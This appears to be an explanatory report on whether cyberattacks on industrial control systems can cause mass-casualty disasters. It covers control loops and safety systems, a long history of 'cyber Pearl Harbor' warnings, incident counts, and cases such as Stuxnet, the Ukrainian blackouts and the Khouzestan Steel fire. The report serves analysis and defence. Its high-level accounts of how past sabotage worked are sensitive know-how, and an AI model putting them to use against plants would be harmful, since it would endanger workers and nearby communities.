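# Can cyberattacks cause mass-casualty industrial disasters? The warnings, the record and the effect of AI

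## What would count as a mass-casualty industrial cyberattack?

In this report, a mass-casualty industrial cyberattack is a deliberate attack on the computers that run a physical process, such as a refinery, a power grid or a waterworks, that kills or seriously injures more than about 50 people. The public record contains no such attack. Officials, engineers and scholars have argued since the 1990s about whether one is coming, and much of their disagreement comes from using different definitions.

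Computers now control industrial processes that can cause fires, explosions or poisonings, and many of those computers connect to the internet, directly or indirectly. Intruders have already broken into plants and power grids, and in a few cases they have damaged machinery. People who warn of mass-casualty attacks argue that a lethal one now requires only that someone with the skill decide to carry it out. They also argue that AI that finds and exploits software weaknesses will give more people that skill.

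Skeptics say that after three decades of warnings, no publicly confirmed cyberattack has killed anyone by damaging an industrial plant, and that almost all attacks steal data or interrupt work. They argue that wrecking a plant requires rare knowledge, that plants have safeguards no hacker can reach through a network, and that the governments capable of such an attack have reasons not to carry it out.

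### A heated tank and its controls

When a chemical plant heats a liquid in a closed steel tank, the liquid gives off vapor, which raises the pressure. If the pressure gets high enough, the tank ruptures.

Sensors on the tank measure temperature and pressure and send the readings to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that commands pumps, valves and motors. The PLC stores a set point, the temperature engineers have chosen for the liquid, and turns the heater down when a reading is above it or up when a reading is below it. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), the handbook of the US standards institute NIST, calls this a control loop. The part that does the physical work, here the heater's switch, is called an actuator. Loops repeat every few milliseconds or every few minutes, depending on the process, often too fast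 for a person to keep up with.

An operator in a control room monitors the tank on a display called the human-machine interface. It shows readings, alarms and past trends, and the operator can use it to change the set point. Operators usually cannot see the liquid itself, so they rely on sensors, cables and software, and an intruder might tamper with any of these.

A safety instrumented system (SIS) has its own sensors, logic computer and actuators. Unlike the ordinary controls, it acts only when the pressure or temperature crosses a fixed limit. It then forces the process into a safe state, which for the tank means cutting off the heat. Chemical plants, refineries and nuclear facilities are typical places to find one. Designers used to isolate the SIS completely from the ordinary controls, but some newer designs let the two exchange information, or even combine them in a single device from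 one vendor, as Stouffer and colleagues describe. This is convenient for engineers, but it also opens a path from the ordinary controls to the SIS that the older arrangement lacked.

A relief valve sits on top of the tank. A spring holds it shut until the pressure inside overcomes the spring, and then the valve opens and releases vapor until the pressure drops. A purely mechanical valve contains no computer, so no command sent over a network can hold it closed. It can still fail because of corrosion, a blockage or a sizing error. Engineers call each independent safeguard, programmable or mechanical, a protection layer, and how hard the layers are for an attacker to defeat depends on how they combine.

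The sensors, PLC, display and actuators together form an industrial control system (ICS). Operational technology (OT) is a wider term for all computing that monitors or controls physical equipment, including the systems that run railway signals and office heating. The control system of a pipeline or power grid has much the same parts as the tank's, but they are spread over many remote sites that report to one control center.

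Information technology (IT) is the rest of a company's computing, such as email, payroll and orders. Plants once kept their OT isolated from IT, on specialized hardware with its own communication protocols. Then cheap standard networking replaced much of that equipment. Managers wanted production figures on their office computers, and engineers and vendors wanted to diagnose faults remotely, so plants connected the two networks. An intruder who gets into the office network may be able to reach the plant through these connections. Old equipment adds to the risk. Stouffer and colleagues put the working life of OT components at 10 to 15 years, against three to five for IT. Owners also often have to schedule an outage days or weeks before installing a software update, because the process cannot simply stop for a reboot.

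### The ladder of outcomes

An attack on the company that owns the tank could end in very different ways.

| Outcome | Meaning | At the heated tank |
|---|---|---|
| Data theft | Intruders copy information | A competitor obtains the recipe |
| Disruption | Service or production stops; equipment and people are unharmed | The plant stands idle for a week |
| Physical damage | Equipment breaks or material escapes | The heater burns out, or vapor leaks into an empty yard |
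| Individual deaths | People die, but the dead and seriously injured number no more than about 50 | The tank bursts beside a maintenance crew |
| Mass casualties | More than about 50 people die or suffer serious injury | A toxic cloud reaches the next town |

The ladder ranks harm. An attack need not pass through every level, so losing a week's output does not mean that a plant is partway to an explosion.

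Few cyberattacks reported in the news target physical equipment. *Categorizing and Assessing the Severity of Disruptive Cyber Events* (Harry and Gallagher, 2017) sorted 2,030 events that English-language sources had reported between January 2014 and August 2016. About two-thirds (1,362) stole information. Of the 668 that disrupted something, 642 were vandalized websites, hijacked accounts or floods of traffic that knocked a service offline, and seven were attacks on physical equipment. The data are old and, by the paper's own account, not a representative sample.

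Even the seven may not all have involved physical damage, because the category includes disabling the controls of equipment as well as destroying it. Harry and Gallagher's example is a Ukrainian power company where intruders disconnected breakers and cut off thousands of customers. The breakers opened on command, so the attack disrupted service without breaking them, unlike Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant.

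Much of the disagreement between the two camps comes from referring to different levels of harm. Leon Panetta, US defense secretary from 2011 to 2013, compared a future cyberattack to Pearl Harbor, Japan's surprise attack on the American fleet in 1941, but he did not always mean the same thing by it. *Is Cyberattack the Next Pearl Harbor?* quotes him as saying at his confirmation hearing that the next Pearl Harbor could be an attack that "cripples America's electrical grid and its security and financial systems", which would be disruption on a huge scale. In October 2012, he spoke of "physical destruction and the loss of life", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Cyber Pearl Harbor'* (2012).

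Not everyone shifts between meanings like this. Sean Lawson and Michael Middleton, who study rhetoric, traced the Pearl Harbor comparison through 25 years of American debate. In C4ISRNET's *Is Pearl Harbor still a valid cyber metaphor* (2019), they concluded that its meaning has been largely stable, centered on catastrophic physical effects. But the newest warnings are mostly about less severe events. Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, attacks AI companies for rehearsing the aftermath of a major AI-related disaster, and he treats their scenario as another version of a cyber-doom story that has failed to come true for thirty years. According to the Axios report he quotes, the companies think the event would most likely be a cyberattack that cuts people off from banking, the internet, or even power and water. Lawson's main complaint, that frightening stories are a way to push Congress, may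 well be fair, but the absence of mass deaths so far is not evidence against a forecast of lost services. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, report that AI's boosters and its fiercest critics now agree that cyber disruptions will become a way of life, which one can accept without expecting anyone to blow up a refinery.

A short VICE article makes claims about two different levels of harm. It quotes a security expert, Meredith Patterson, who calls it "remarkably easy" to set a natural gas plant on fire by interfering with it, and it repeats a common remark among skeptics that squirrels disrupt the grid more than hackers do. The article gives no evidence for either claim. Both could be true, since squirrels cause outages and Patterson was talking about a fire.

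Official severity scales also group very different levels of harm together. In the US government's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan*, the top level, "Emergency", covers an imminent threat to large-scale infrastructure services, to the security of the national government or to citizens' lives, so a long blackout and an attack that kills many people can get the same grade. The top British category likewise includes both serious disruption of critical infrastructure and loss of life, according to CPO Magazine. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) put no incident in that category in its 2025 review, but the number of "nationally significant" incidents rose in a year from 89 to 204, so people can accurately cite the same review to support either alarm or reassurance. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC warned of AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years,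 which could mean anything from a locked billing system to an explosion.

### Which events and which deaths

A count of deadly cyberattacks should include only deliberate attacks, not accidental computer failures. In November 2026 a run of outages in the United States hit Microsoft, several banks and air traffic, where a nationwide ground stop halted flights for hours. Many people suspected an attack. *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* (Skinner, 2026) reported that officials found no evidence that the failures were coordinated or malicious, and that they traced the ground stop to an upgrade of aging equipment. If the tank's heater stays on, the physical result is the same whether the cause is a saboteur or a programmer's mistake. An accident can therefore show what a process is physically capable of, but it is no evidence that anyone could bring about the same result on purpose,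 or would want to. Some official definitions don't separate accidents from attacks. The American response plan counts as a "cyber incident" any event that could endanger information or information systems, with no mention of intent, so a botched update would qualify. Stouffer and colleagues list adversarial events separately from accidental, structural and environmental ones, which is the better practice.

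How an attack causes deaths also matters. It can kill people near the site, for example by bursting a tank, or far away, by causing a blackout that stops a ventilator or leaves a house too cold. A blackout can do this without any damage to the power station. If people are harmed, the outage no longer belongs on the disruption rung. An outage may also spread. Stouffer and colleagues describe how the loss of one communications network could take a large generating unit offline and set off a cascade of failures across a grid, with effects on refineries and water treatment.

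Deaths from lost services are hard to count. James Andrew Lewis, a prominent skeptic at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, writes in *Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe* (2020) that no one died in the 2003 blackout on the American East Coast. The blackout was not a cyberattack, but he uses it as a model of what one might do. Whether he is right about the deaths depends partly on the method of counting. A search for people whom the outage visibly killed can give a different answer from a comparison of all deaths in those days with the usual number. Deaths from lost services therefore need to be counted separately from deaths caused by a damaged plant.

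A cyberattack on a hospital can kill without any industrial process going wrong. If it locks the hospital's records, treatment may be delayed and a patient may die. Such a death is relevant to whether cyberattacks can kill at all, but has little bearing on whether a hacker can make a chemical plant explode. Current warnings often don't separate the two kinds of harm. An open letter with more than 100 signatories, covered in CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026), concerned AI-enabled attacks on hospitals, technology firms and other companies. Not every attack on an industrial company counts as industrial, either. Harry and Gallagher list a ransomware infection, in which criminals scramble data and demand payment, at a water and electricity utility in Lansing, Michigan. It disabled email and the internal network, and they class it as an attack on data.

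To confirm that a cyberattack killed someone at a plant, investigators have to establish that intruders got into its systems, that their actions rather than a fault caused the accident, and that the accident caused the death. Explosions destroy evidence, and owners and governments may prefer not to disclose an attack. Harry and Gallagher note that some significant events stay secret, so a count of confirmed cases is a minimum. Counting every rumor would be worse, though, because someone suggests hackers were responsible after almost any large industrial accident. Suspected cases are worth examining as a separate category.

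### Why 50?

The figure comes from California's Senate Bill 53, a September 2025 law on the largest AI models. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The law defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The number already has a practical use, because large developers must publish how they assess and reduce such risks.

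The threshold of about 50 people has no basis in engineering. A California State Assembly committee analysis records that an earlier version of the bill set it at more than 100, and legislators halved it although nothing about refineries or waterworks had changed. A round number is still useful because it separates a terrible workplace accident from the kind of event that the gravest warnings describe. The threshold is approximate because whether an explosion injured 49 people or 51 should not change anyone's view of the danger.

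This report uses only the casualty figure from the law. The statute counts a cyberattack when an AI model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", so that clause would generally exclude an attack by a human team that used AI as a tool to blow up a plant. Such an attack should count here, and so should one that used no AI. The report leaves out the law's billion-dollar threshold because an attack that ruined a refinery but hurt nobody would be physical damage rather than mass casualties.

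Lewis's definition of a catastrophe requires "damaging mass effect, including casualties and destruction". He gives no number, and he requires both kinds of harm, whereas the Californian law accepts either. Poisoned drinking water that killed 200 people but broke no equipment would pass the threshold of 50 but would not clearly meet his definition. An explosion that killed 60 refinery workers would also pass the threshold, but might be too small for Lewis, whose examples of catastrophe are Covid-19 and a summer of California wildfires.

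## Who predicted a "cyber Pearl Harbor", and on what grounds?

Winn Schwartau, an American computer-security analyst, warned Congress of an "electronic Pearl Harbor" in 1991. Officials have repeated the phrase ever since, often replacing "electronic" with "digital" or "cyber". The early warnings were mostly about blackouts and paralyzed networks, and explicit talk of deaths came later. Those who gave the warnings rarely said when the attack would come or how likely it was, so most of the warnings are hard to test.

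### From Schwartau to Panetta

In *Information Warfare*, Schwartau (1994) wrote about "Information Warriors", a loose category that included hackers, criminals and spies. In an introduction added after the first printing, he claimed that the events of 1994 had confirmed nearly all his predictions. His examples were mostly stolen passwords, telephone fraud, industrial espionage and leaked personal records, so by his own standard much of the book came true within a year without an attack destroying an industrial plant. In a preface written in 2000, he said that the Pearl Harbor he had predicted had "thankfully" not occurred, and he gave no date by which he expected it.

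The Pentagon tested its defenses in June 1997, in an exercise called Eligible Receiver. Hackers from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spying agency, played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces trying to make Washington change its policies. Using off-the-shelf equipment and tools commonly available on the internet, the NSA team got far enough into Defense Department networks to seriously degrade military command and control. The scenario also included attacks on the power grids and emergency telephone lines of eight American cities. *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) describes the exercise from declassified papers.

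The NSA team broke into military networks but did not cause any blackouts. "We didn't really let them take down the power system", John Hamre, the deputy defense secretary, said in 1998, adding that the team had to prove it knew how. George Smith, an early skeptic, quoted the remark in *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1998) and objected that the Pentagon would not publish the proof. He also thought the attack on the emergency lines was silly. The team assumed that if it emailed as many people as possible to say that 911 had failed, everyone who read the message would dial 911 and overload it. Smith pointed out that many Americans had no email and that many of those who did would recognize a hoax.

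The violent incidents Martelle describes in Eligible Receiver were a ship hijacking, which role-players acted out at sea, and attacks on two satellite-tracking sites, one with hostages. None involved hacked machinery. *A cyber wake-up call rings on after 18 years* (Sobczak, 2015) reports that the official assessment warned of attacks "capable of large-scale civil and military disruptions". A Joint Chiefs of Staff briefing on the exercise's lessons listed problems such as a poor ability to detect attacks and the lack of any structure for coordinating a defense. The exercise was therefore good evidence that the military could not protect its networks, weaker evidence about the power grid, and almost no evidence about whether hackers could kill people.

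Richard Clarke, who coordinated infrastructure protection and counterterrorism in Bill Clinton's White House, gave a similar warning on December 7, 1998, the anniversary of Pearl Harbor. USIS Washington File's *Excerpts* (1998) quotes him as saying that an attack would be "much, much worse than Pearl Harbor" because it would hit civilian infrastructure and industry nationwide. He compared the effect to an earthquake or hurricane striking everywhere at once.

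Clarke admitted that nobody could count an enemy's battleships in an electronic war. He argued instead from American weakness, citing Eligible Receiver and a break-in at military computers earlier that year, which officials first blamed on Iraq and then traced to two teenagers. If teenagers could do that, he reasoned, a determined enemy could do far more. This is a fair argument that the computers were easy to break into, but it doesn't address whether anyone could use that access to cause physical damage, or wanted to.

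In 2000, at a conference organized by Microsoft, Clarke said that several countries had set up information-warfare units and that some were already mapping American networks. In CBS News' *Digital Pearl Harbor Warning* (2000), he said that a war in cyberspace may be "improbable" but that "it could happen". The Register's *Communists, Blofeld et al plan cyber Pearl Harbor for US* (2000) quotes him as saying that attackers might be able to shut down systems including power grids, telecommunications and military command. Neither report says that he predicted deaths. In Michigan Public's *Richard Clarke on the Growing Cyberwar Threat* (2010), he warned of more physical damage, saying that a cyberattack could blow up pipelines and damage power grids so badly that blackouts would last a long time.

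Panetta gave the most explicit warning, speaking to business executives in New York on October 11, 2012. In *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack*, Panetta (2012) said that an "aggressor nation or extremist group" could derail passenger trains or trains loaded with lethal chemicals, contaminate the water supply of major cities, or shut down the power grid across large parts of the country.

A derailed chemical train or a poisoned city water supply could easily cause mass casualties. Panetta spoke of deaths but gave no number. He said a cyberattack could be as destructive as the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001, which killed almost 3,000 people. But his next sentence was about paralyzing the nation, so the comparison probably wasn't a forecast of the death toll.

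Panetta gave no date or probability either. His warning is also hard to test because the most destructive scenarios in his speech combined several cyberattacks with "a physical attack on our country". If bombs went off during a blackout, the event could match his description of a cyber Pearl Harbor even if the bombs caused all the deaths.

His evidence was less dramatic than his scenarios, and both of the attacks he cited were on IT systems. Floods of traffic had slowed the websites of American banks, and a virus called Shamoon had made more than 30,000 computers at the Saudi state oil company useless. His more relevant claim was that intruders had gained access to the control systems of American infrastructure and were trying to build tools that could cause destruction and death. He named no plant and no intruder, so outsiders could not check the claim. He was also seeking support for a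 cybersecurity bill stuck in Congress. *Pentagon Chief Reveals ‘Classified’ Cyber Threats … That You Read in August*, a commentary republished by Brookings, called the speech "heated rhetoric" and said the supposedly newly declassified details had been in the press for two months.

### The Aurora test

The main physical evidence behind the warnings dates from March 2007, when researchers at the Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a diesel generator using only commands. The Department of Homeland Security ran the experiment, called Aurora. CNN's *Mouse click could plunge city into darkness, experts say* (2007) made public a video in which the generator shakes, smokes and stops. Waltman's *Aurora*, an article accompanying 840 pages of released government documents, says that the generator weighed 27 tons and that the test lasted three minutes after almost a year of planning. It also says that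 the generator blew up, which goes further than CNN's description.

The Aurora test showed that commands could break a large machine. Joe Weiss, a control-system specialist, told CNN that many people had assumed the worst a hacker could do to a power plant was to switch it off. The difference matters because operators can restart a plant that has shut down, but a wrecked generator needs repair or replacement.

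The Aurora test did not show that an attacker could kill people this way. A broken generator might kill someone standing beside it. To kill many people through loss of power, an attacker would probably have to destroy enough generators to cause a long blackout, and hospitals and households would have to run out of ways to cope, none of which Aurora tested. The researchers also had their own machine to work on and plenty of time to prepare, which an outside attacker would not have. Robert Jamison, a senior Homeland Security official, told CNN that a real attacker would have to get into a vulnerable control system, get past basic security and understand how the equipment worked.

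Experts extrapolated from the video anyway, mostly to economic damage. Scott Borg, an economist who produced security data for the government, estimated that a three-month blackout across a third of the country would cost $700 billion. O. Sami Saydjari, of a nonprofit called Professionals for Cyber Defense, said that a terrorist group or a state could mount a "strategic attack" on the United States for about $5 million after three to five years of preparation. His estimate is more specific than anything in Panetta's speech, but it only describes what someone could do. The lack of such an attack by 2012 doesn't refute it, because perhaps nobody tried.

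### Did the warnings exaggerate?

Sean Lawson has long criticized what he calls cyber-doom scenarios. His *Beyond Cyber-Doom* compares them with the history of technology, military history and research on how people behave in disasters. He concludes that they are unrealistic and belong to a long Western tradition of fearing technology out of control. Lawson and Middleton studied the Pearl Harbor comparison and found that government officials did the most to spread it, and that the news media repeated their claims uncritically. The claims often lacked supporting evidence and were vague about who would attack, as Panetta was when he referred to an "aggressor nation or extremist group".

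Some of the people giving the warnings had reasons to make them frightening. James Andrew Lewis of CSIS tells of a man who helped write one of the first reports on cyber catastrophe, in the 1990s. When asked later why he had warned of a cyber Pearl Harbor when it clearly was not going to happen, the man said he had hoped to scare people into action. Lewis does not name him, so the story is hard to check, and it concerns only one person. Clarke said in his 1998 speech that the phrase was useful for getting people's attention, which is better evidence because it is on the record. Another reason was financial. Smith noted that a main author of a 1997 Pentagon advisory report, which urged $580 million in research spending on computer security, was an executive at a company that sold computer security.

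A warning given for a bad motive can still be true, so a number that proves unfounded when checked is a clearer sign of inflation. During the 1990s, officials and journalists often repeated that hackers had broken into Pentagon computers 250,000 times in 1995. Smith explained that the Pentagon had received about 500 reports and multiplied them by 500, because it assumed that victims reported only one intrusion in 500.

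Critics also think the metaphor did harm. Lawson and Middleton argued in C4ISRNET that people who use fear to win attention tend to assume that more fear will work better, and that the resulting scenarios can obscure more likely threats. Their example is Russia's interference in the 2016 American election, which did not involve the kind of attack on infrastructure that officials had described for 25 years. A Cato Institute commentary objects to applying the phrase to large thefts of government data, arguing that a real cyber Pearl Harbor would be a catastrophe nobody could miss. That is a sensible rule for judging the prediction, because otherwise any serious data breach could count as fulfilling it.

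Defenders of the warnings reply that the warnings may have prompted the defenses that prevented such an attack. Schwartau argued this in 2000, acknowledging that some people thought him a Chicken Little but saying that the debate had led to more security than he had thought possible. The argument has some support. Eligible Receiver led the Pentagon to create its first joint cyber command, the forerunner of today's US Cyber Command, in December 1998. After Aurora, the government worked with electric companies on changes to software and hardware, and nuclear regulators began inspecting plants to check that they had made the fix. Jamison told CNN that "a lot of risk has been taken off the table".

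A repair prevents an attack only if someone would otherwise have attempted one, though, and Jamison said in the same interview that nobody appeared to be trying to exploit the weakness. The wider response was also patchy. Security experts asked President George W. Bush in 2002 for a massive national cyber-defense program, and CNN reported five years later that it did not exist. Herb Lin, a cyber-policy scholar at Stanford, made a similar point to Sobczak about Eligible Receiver, saying that a loud alarm clock doesn't stop anyone from going back to sleep. The reply is therefore most convincing for particular repairs, such as the one after Aurora, and much less convincing as an explanation for three decades without a catastrophe.

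Control Global's *A critical look at the CSIS Report “Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe”* (2020) defends the warnings differently. It says that Russia and China have already planted malicious software and hardware in the American grid. On this view, the predicted attack has not happened because there has been no war, and peacetime is a poor guide to how the two countries would use what they have planted.

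### The warning in 2026

Many recent warnings concern prepositioning, which means gaining access to a system in peacetime and keeping it for use in a later conflict. Joshi (2026) argues in *Why the old approach to cyberattacks no longer works* that leaders can no longer assume intruders want an immediate gain. He writes that an attack during a crisis could cut people off from food, energy, health care or emergency services.

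Joshua Corman, a former strategist at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, turned this idea into a war game for insurers in New York. *Глобальний кібертероризм наближається* (2026), InternetUA's Ukrainian summary of a WIRED report, describes the scenario. In July 2027, amid tension over Taiwan, hackers strike 5,000 American water utilities at once, damaging equipment and bursting mains. By the second day, data centers are failing for lack of cooling water, and thousands of hospitals without ventilation or air conditioning have to evacuate patients in the summer heat. Insulin runs short. People could certainly die in such a crisis, mostly from lost services rather than at the damaged waterworks, but the summary gives no death toll. The 2027 date is part of the game's setting, not a forecast. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, inspired the scenario. It has spent more than three years getting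 into American infrastructure but has not yet used its access to destroy anything.

Smaller attacks on water systems have made these fears more concrete. *America's Water Systems Are Under Attack. We Are Not Ready* (Noyes, 2026) reports that utilities in at least seven states told the FBI of attacks in July 2026. *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky, 2026) calls for federal help, including hands-on support for small utilities.

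Some forecasters now give odds and a deadline, partly because they expect AI to make attacks easier. VandeHei and Allen reported agreement among more than 50 leaders in government, business, AI and cybersecurity that cyber disruptions were coming in the next 18 months. Their article also quotes the hedge fund Bridgewater, which said in November 2026 that it was managing money on the basis of "a one-in-three chance of an economically destabilizing attack within the next year". Unlike Panetta's warning, Bridgewater's forecast has a deadline, November 2027, but an attack that caused a financial panic without hurting anyone would fulfill it.

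## What have cyberattacks on industry actually done?

Most cyberattacks on industry have stopped work without breaking anything. In far fewer cases, attackers deliberately interfered with machinery. The results include a sewage spill, wrecked centrifuges, two blackouts and, in October 2026, fires in French supermarkets. None of these cases has a publicly confirmed death or injury.

### The counts

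The most useful count comes from Waterfall Security Solutions, which sells security equipment to industrial plants, and ICS STRIVE, a public repository of incidents. Their *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (Ginter, Hale and Walhof, 2026) includes an attack only if it was deliberate, became public and had a physical consequence in manufacturing, heavy industry, building automation, transport or similar infrastructure. It excludes accidents, software faults, plain data theft, and attacks on hospitals and telephone networks. The whole team has to agree, with high confidence, that a case qualifies.

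Ginter and colleagues counted 68 attacks worldwide in 2023, 76 in 2024 and 57 in 2025 under these rules. They consider these figures an underestimate, partly because they lacked access to reports in some languages and distrusted many reports from censored war zones.

An attack counts as having a "physical consequence" if it injures people, wrecks equipment or merely delays production, and most of the cases that Ginter and colleagues describe are delays or stoppages. Most of the 57 attacks belong on the disruption level of the ladder, although a reader could easily picture 57 broken plants when Ginter writes, in *Consequential OT Breaches Dropped in 2025*, that they "caused real-world damage in heavy industry". Only seven affected power, water, oil and gas, or metals and mining, and another 14 affected transportation.

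Criminals cause more of these stoppages than anyone else. Ransomware gangs accounted for 23 of the 57 attacks in 2025, and governments and hacktivists (politically motivated amateurs) for 14. Most of the other 20 were by unknown attackers. Ginter and colleagues make the reasonable guess that these were ransomware too, because hacktivists usually boast about their attacks and attacks by governments are still rare.

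The report's opening page stresses that attacks by states and hacktivists doubled in 2025, from seven to 14. The same data could be presented less alarmingly, because attacks by states fell from six to three while those by hacktivists rose from one to 11. Ginter and colleagues combine the two groups because, they say, many hacktivists now have at least a government's approval. That is reasonable, but percentages mean little when the numbers are this small. The previous edition highlighted a 146% rise in the number of sites affected, but three incidents, which hit 600, 200 and 156 sites, accounted for most of it. Publicly known attacks with physical effects have been few, and their number has changed little since 2022.

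The 14 are also a mixed group. Five had a clear link to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and one was an American military operation that stopped Iran's air defenses from firing. In another, the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea because a state had jammed the satellite signals it used to navigate. The grounding was a physical consequence, but jamming a signal doesn't require breaking into a computer.

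The total fell because there were fewer ransomware attacks, which had accounted for 45 of the incidents in 2024. Ginter suggests some reasons, which he calls speculation. Police took down several gangs' servers, arrests and sanctions may have scared off recruits, and a major supplier to the criminal market vanished in mid-2025. Companies may also be disclosing less because they fear being sued if they get a detail wrong. If so, the number of incidents fell by less than the count shows.

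Ginter expects the numbers to rise again. He may be right, but his employer sells hardware that lets data flow out of a plant and not back in, and the report recommends that kind of hardware. The count deserves more trust than the forecast because anyone can check it against the published list of incidents, and because the team opened its report with the decline even though that was unlikely to help sales.

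### How an attack on an office stops a factory

Many of these attacks never reached the computers that run machinery. Ginter and colleagues describe four ways a cyberattack can lead to a stoppage, which the heated tank can illustrate. In an OT compromise, intruders get into the tank's own controls and misuse or disable them. In a precautionary shutdown, intruders have reached the office network, and managers stop the process until they know how far the intrusion has spread. With an IT dependency, the tank still works, but the company has lost the software it needs to take orders or schedule trucks. The attack may also hit a supplier or customer, leaving the plant without ingredients or anyone to sell to.

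In earlier years, OT compromises, precautionary shutdowns and IT dependencies each caused about 30% of the stoppages, and supply chains caused the other 10%. The team did not produce a breakdown for 2025 because 65% of public reports had too little detail. Many companies now disclose little more than securities regulators require, and some don't make clear whether the "operations" they lost were in an office or a factory.

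The best-known precautionary shutdown happened in May 2021, when ransomware hit the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carried almost half of the fuel used on the American East Coast. The intruders had not operated any pumps or valves, but the company closed the pipeline for about five days, and drivers queued for gasoline.

Meat plants in Russia depend on a government IT system for the certificates they need before they can accept animal products. In 2025 attackers twice knocked the system offline by flooding it with traffic. Some plants switched to paper certificates, but others had automated the process and no longer had a paper procedure, so they stopped work for days. In the same year ransomware crippled Collins Aerospace check-in software shared by many airports, and flight cancellations or delays continued at some of them for up to 16 days.

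Such attacks can be expensive. In 2025, an apparent ransomware attack closed the British factories of the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for more than a month. Ginter and colleagues estimate that it cost the company about $1 billion and the British economy $2.5 billion.

However, the cost of a stoppage is poor evidence of the danger to life. Of the four routes, only an OT compromise gives an intruder any control over heat, pressure or flow. A precautionary shutdown makes an accident less likely, because it puts the process in a safe state while the company investigates. Total losses therefore measure how much companies depend on ordinary software, and ransomware could lead to heavy losses in a year without bringing anyone closer to causing a refinery explosion.

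### Sabotage from 2000 to 2022

Deliberate interference with a physical process is much rarer. An early case began in the first months of 2000 in Maroochy Shire, Queensland, Australia. Pumps in the sewer network stopped when they should have been running, and alarms failed to reach the control center. The equipment was new, so engineers spent weeks looking for faults before they suspected sabotage.

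The attacker was Vitek Boden, who had worked for the contractor that installed the system and had failed to get a job with the local council. For about two months he sent radio commands to the pumping stations, often from his car. Some 800,000 liters of raw sewage, about a third of an Olympic swimming pool, ran into parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel. The sewage killed marine life and turned a creek black, but no one is known to have been injured. Police caught Boden in April 2000, and a court later sentenced him to two years in prison.

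The Maroochy attack showed that one angry person could make a public utility release something harmful. But unlike a typical hacker, Boden knew the system from helping to install it and had the right equipment to communicate with it.

Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in June 2010, required far more resources. It attacked the PLCs at Natanz, an Iranian plant where centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. The malware occasionally changed the centrifuges' speed while the operators' screens showed normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Iran kept enriching uranium, and analysts still disagree about how much time it lost. The attack caused no known casualties. Most experts attribute Stuxnet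 to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially admitted it.

Stuxnet proved that software can break machinery while hiding the fact from its operators, which supports warnings of deadly attacks. Skeptics can reply that it took a lot of effort, since the attackers needed detailed knowledge of one plant and reportedly tested the malware on centrifuges of the same type. The attackers seem to have wanted slow, puzzling breakdowns, so the modest damage doesn't show how much they could have done.

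In December 2014 the BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity office, disclosed an attack on a German steelworks. Intruders had used deceptive emails to enter the office network, then moved into the production network. Control components failed more and more often, until the operators could not shut down a blast furnace in the normal way. The BSI called the resulting damage massive.

The German case may have been the most dangerous of the early ones, since a blast furnace contains molten iron at around 1,500°C, but it is also the one outsiders know least about. The BSI's account is only a few paragraphs long, mentions no injuries and does not identify the company, the date or the attackers. The intruders may have set out to wreck the furnace, which would mean that somebody had the skill to cause this kind of damage on purpose. If they instead broke something they did not understand, then serious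 damage does not always require skill.

The Ukrainian blackouts are much better documented. On December 23, 2015, staff at a regional electricity company watched a cursor move across a screen by itself and open breakers. The attackers had spent months in the networks of three such companies. They switched off about 30 substations, and about 225,000 customers lost power for one to six hours. They also erased computers and ruined the software in some communication devices at the substations, so the companies could not switch everything back on remotely, and crews had to drive out and close the breakers by hand.

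On December 17, 2016, malware called Industroyer automatically opened breakers at a transmission substation near Kyiv. The city lost about a fifth of its power for roughly an hour. In 2020, American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over a series of attacks that included both blackouts.

Both outages were short because the equipment still worked and people could operate it without the computers. A more automated grid with fewer field crews might have taken longer to recover. There are no confirmed deaths from either blackout.

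The Iranian case is the most disputed. On June 27, 2022, a group calling itself Predatory Sparrow announced it had attacked three Iranian steel companies. It published a video that appears to come from cameras inside one of them, Khouzestan Steel. In it, workers leave the area, and minutes later a machine spills molten steel and starts a fire. The group said it had taken care to protect innocent people. Khouzestan Steel stopped work, but its chief executive said the company had foiled the attack and prevented structural damage to the production lines.

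The attackers wanted credit and the company wanted to avoid embarrassment, so both had reason to misrepresent what happened. If the video is genuine, the group deliberately caused a dangerous accident in a working plant, and people survived because they were not standing next to it. Observers have often linked the group to Israel, which has not confirmed any connection. The group said it was trying to avoid deaths. The attackers behind Triton, malware that targeted the safety system of a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, made no such claim, but their attack caused shutdowns and no physical damage.

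### Norway and Poland in 2025

In April 2025 somebody took control of a valve at a small dam in Bremanger, in western Norway, and left it fully open for about four hours. Norway's security police later blamed pro-Russian hackers. Ginter and colleagues write that hacktivists "opened floodgates", which makes the incident sound more dangerous than it was. The valve released about 500 extra liters of water a second into a riverbed that could carry about 20,000, so nobody was in danger. In another low-skill attack that year, hacktivists briefly stopped a small hydroelectric plant in Poland. In both places the attackers had found control equipment connected directly to the internet.

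Poland suffered a much more serious attack on December 29, 2025. Ginter and colleagues summarize the findings of CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, which investigated it. Russian attackers who had been in some of the networks for months struck more than 30 wind and solar sites, a manufacturing company, and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. They erased or corrupted the software inside control devices. Electricity and heat kept flowing, so Ginter and colleagues class the attack as a near miss and exclude it from their count of 57.

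CERT Polska calculated that the wind and solar sites were too small to disturb the national grid even if all of them had stopped at once. The attack on the heating plant is more worrying, because losing the plant in late December could have left many people without heat.

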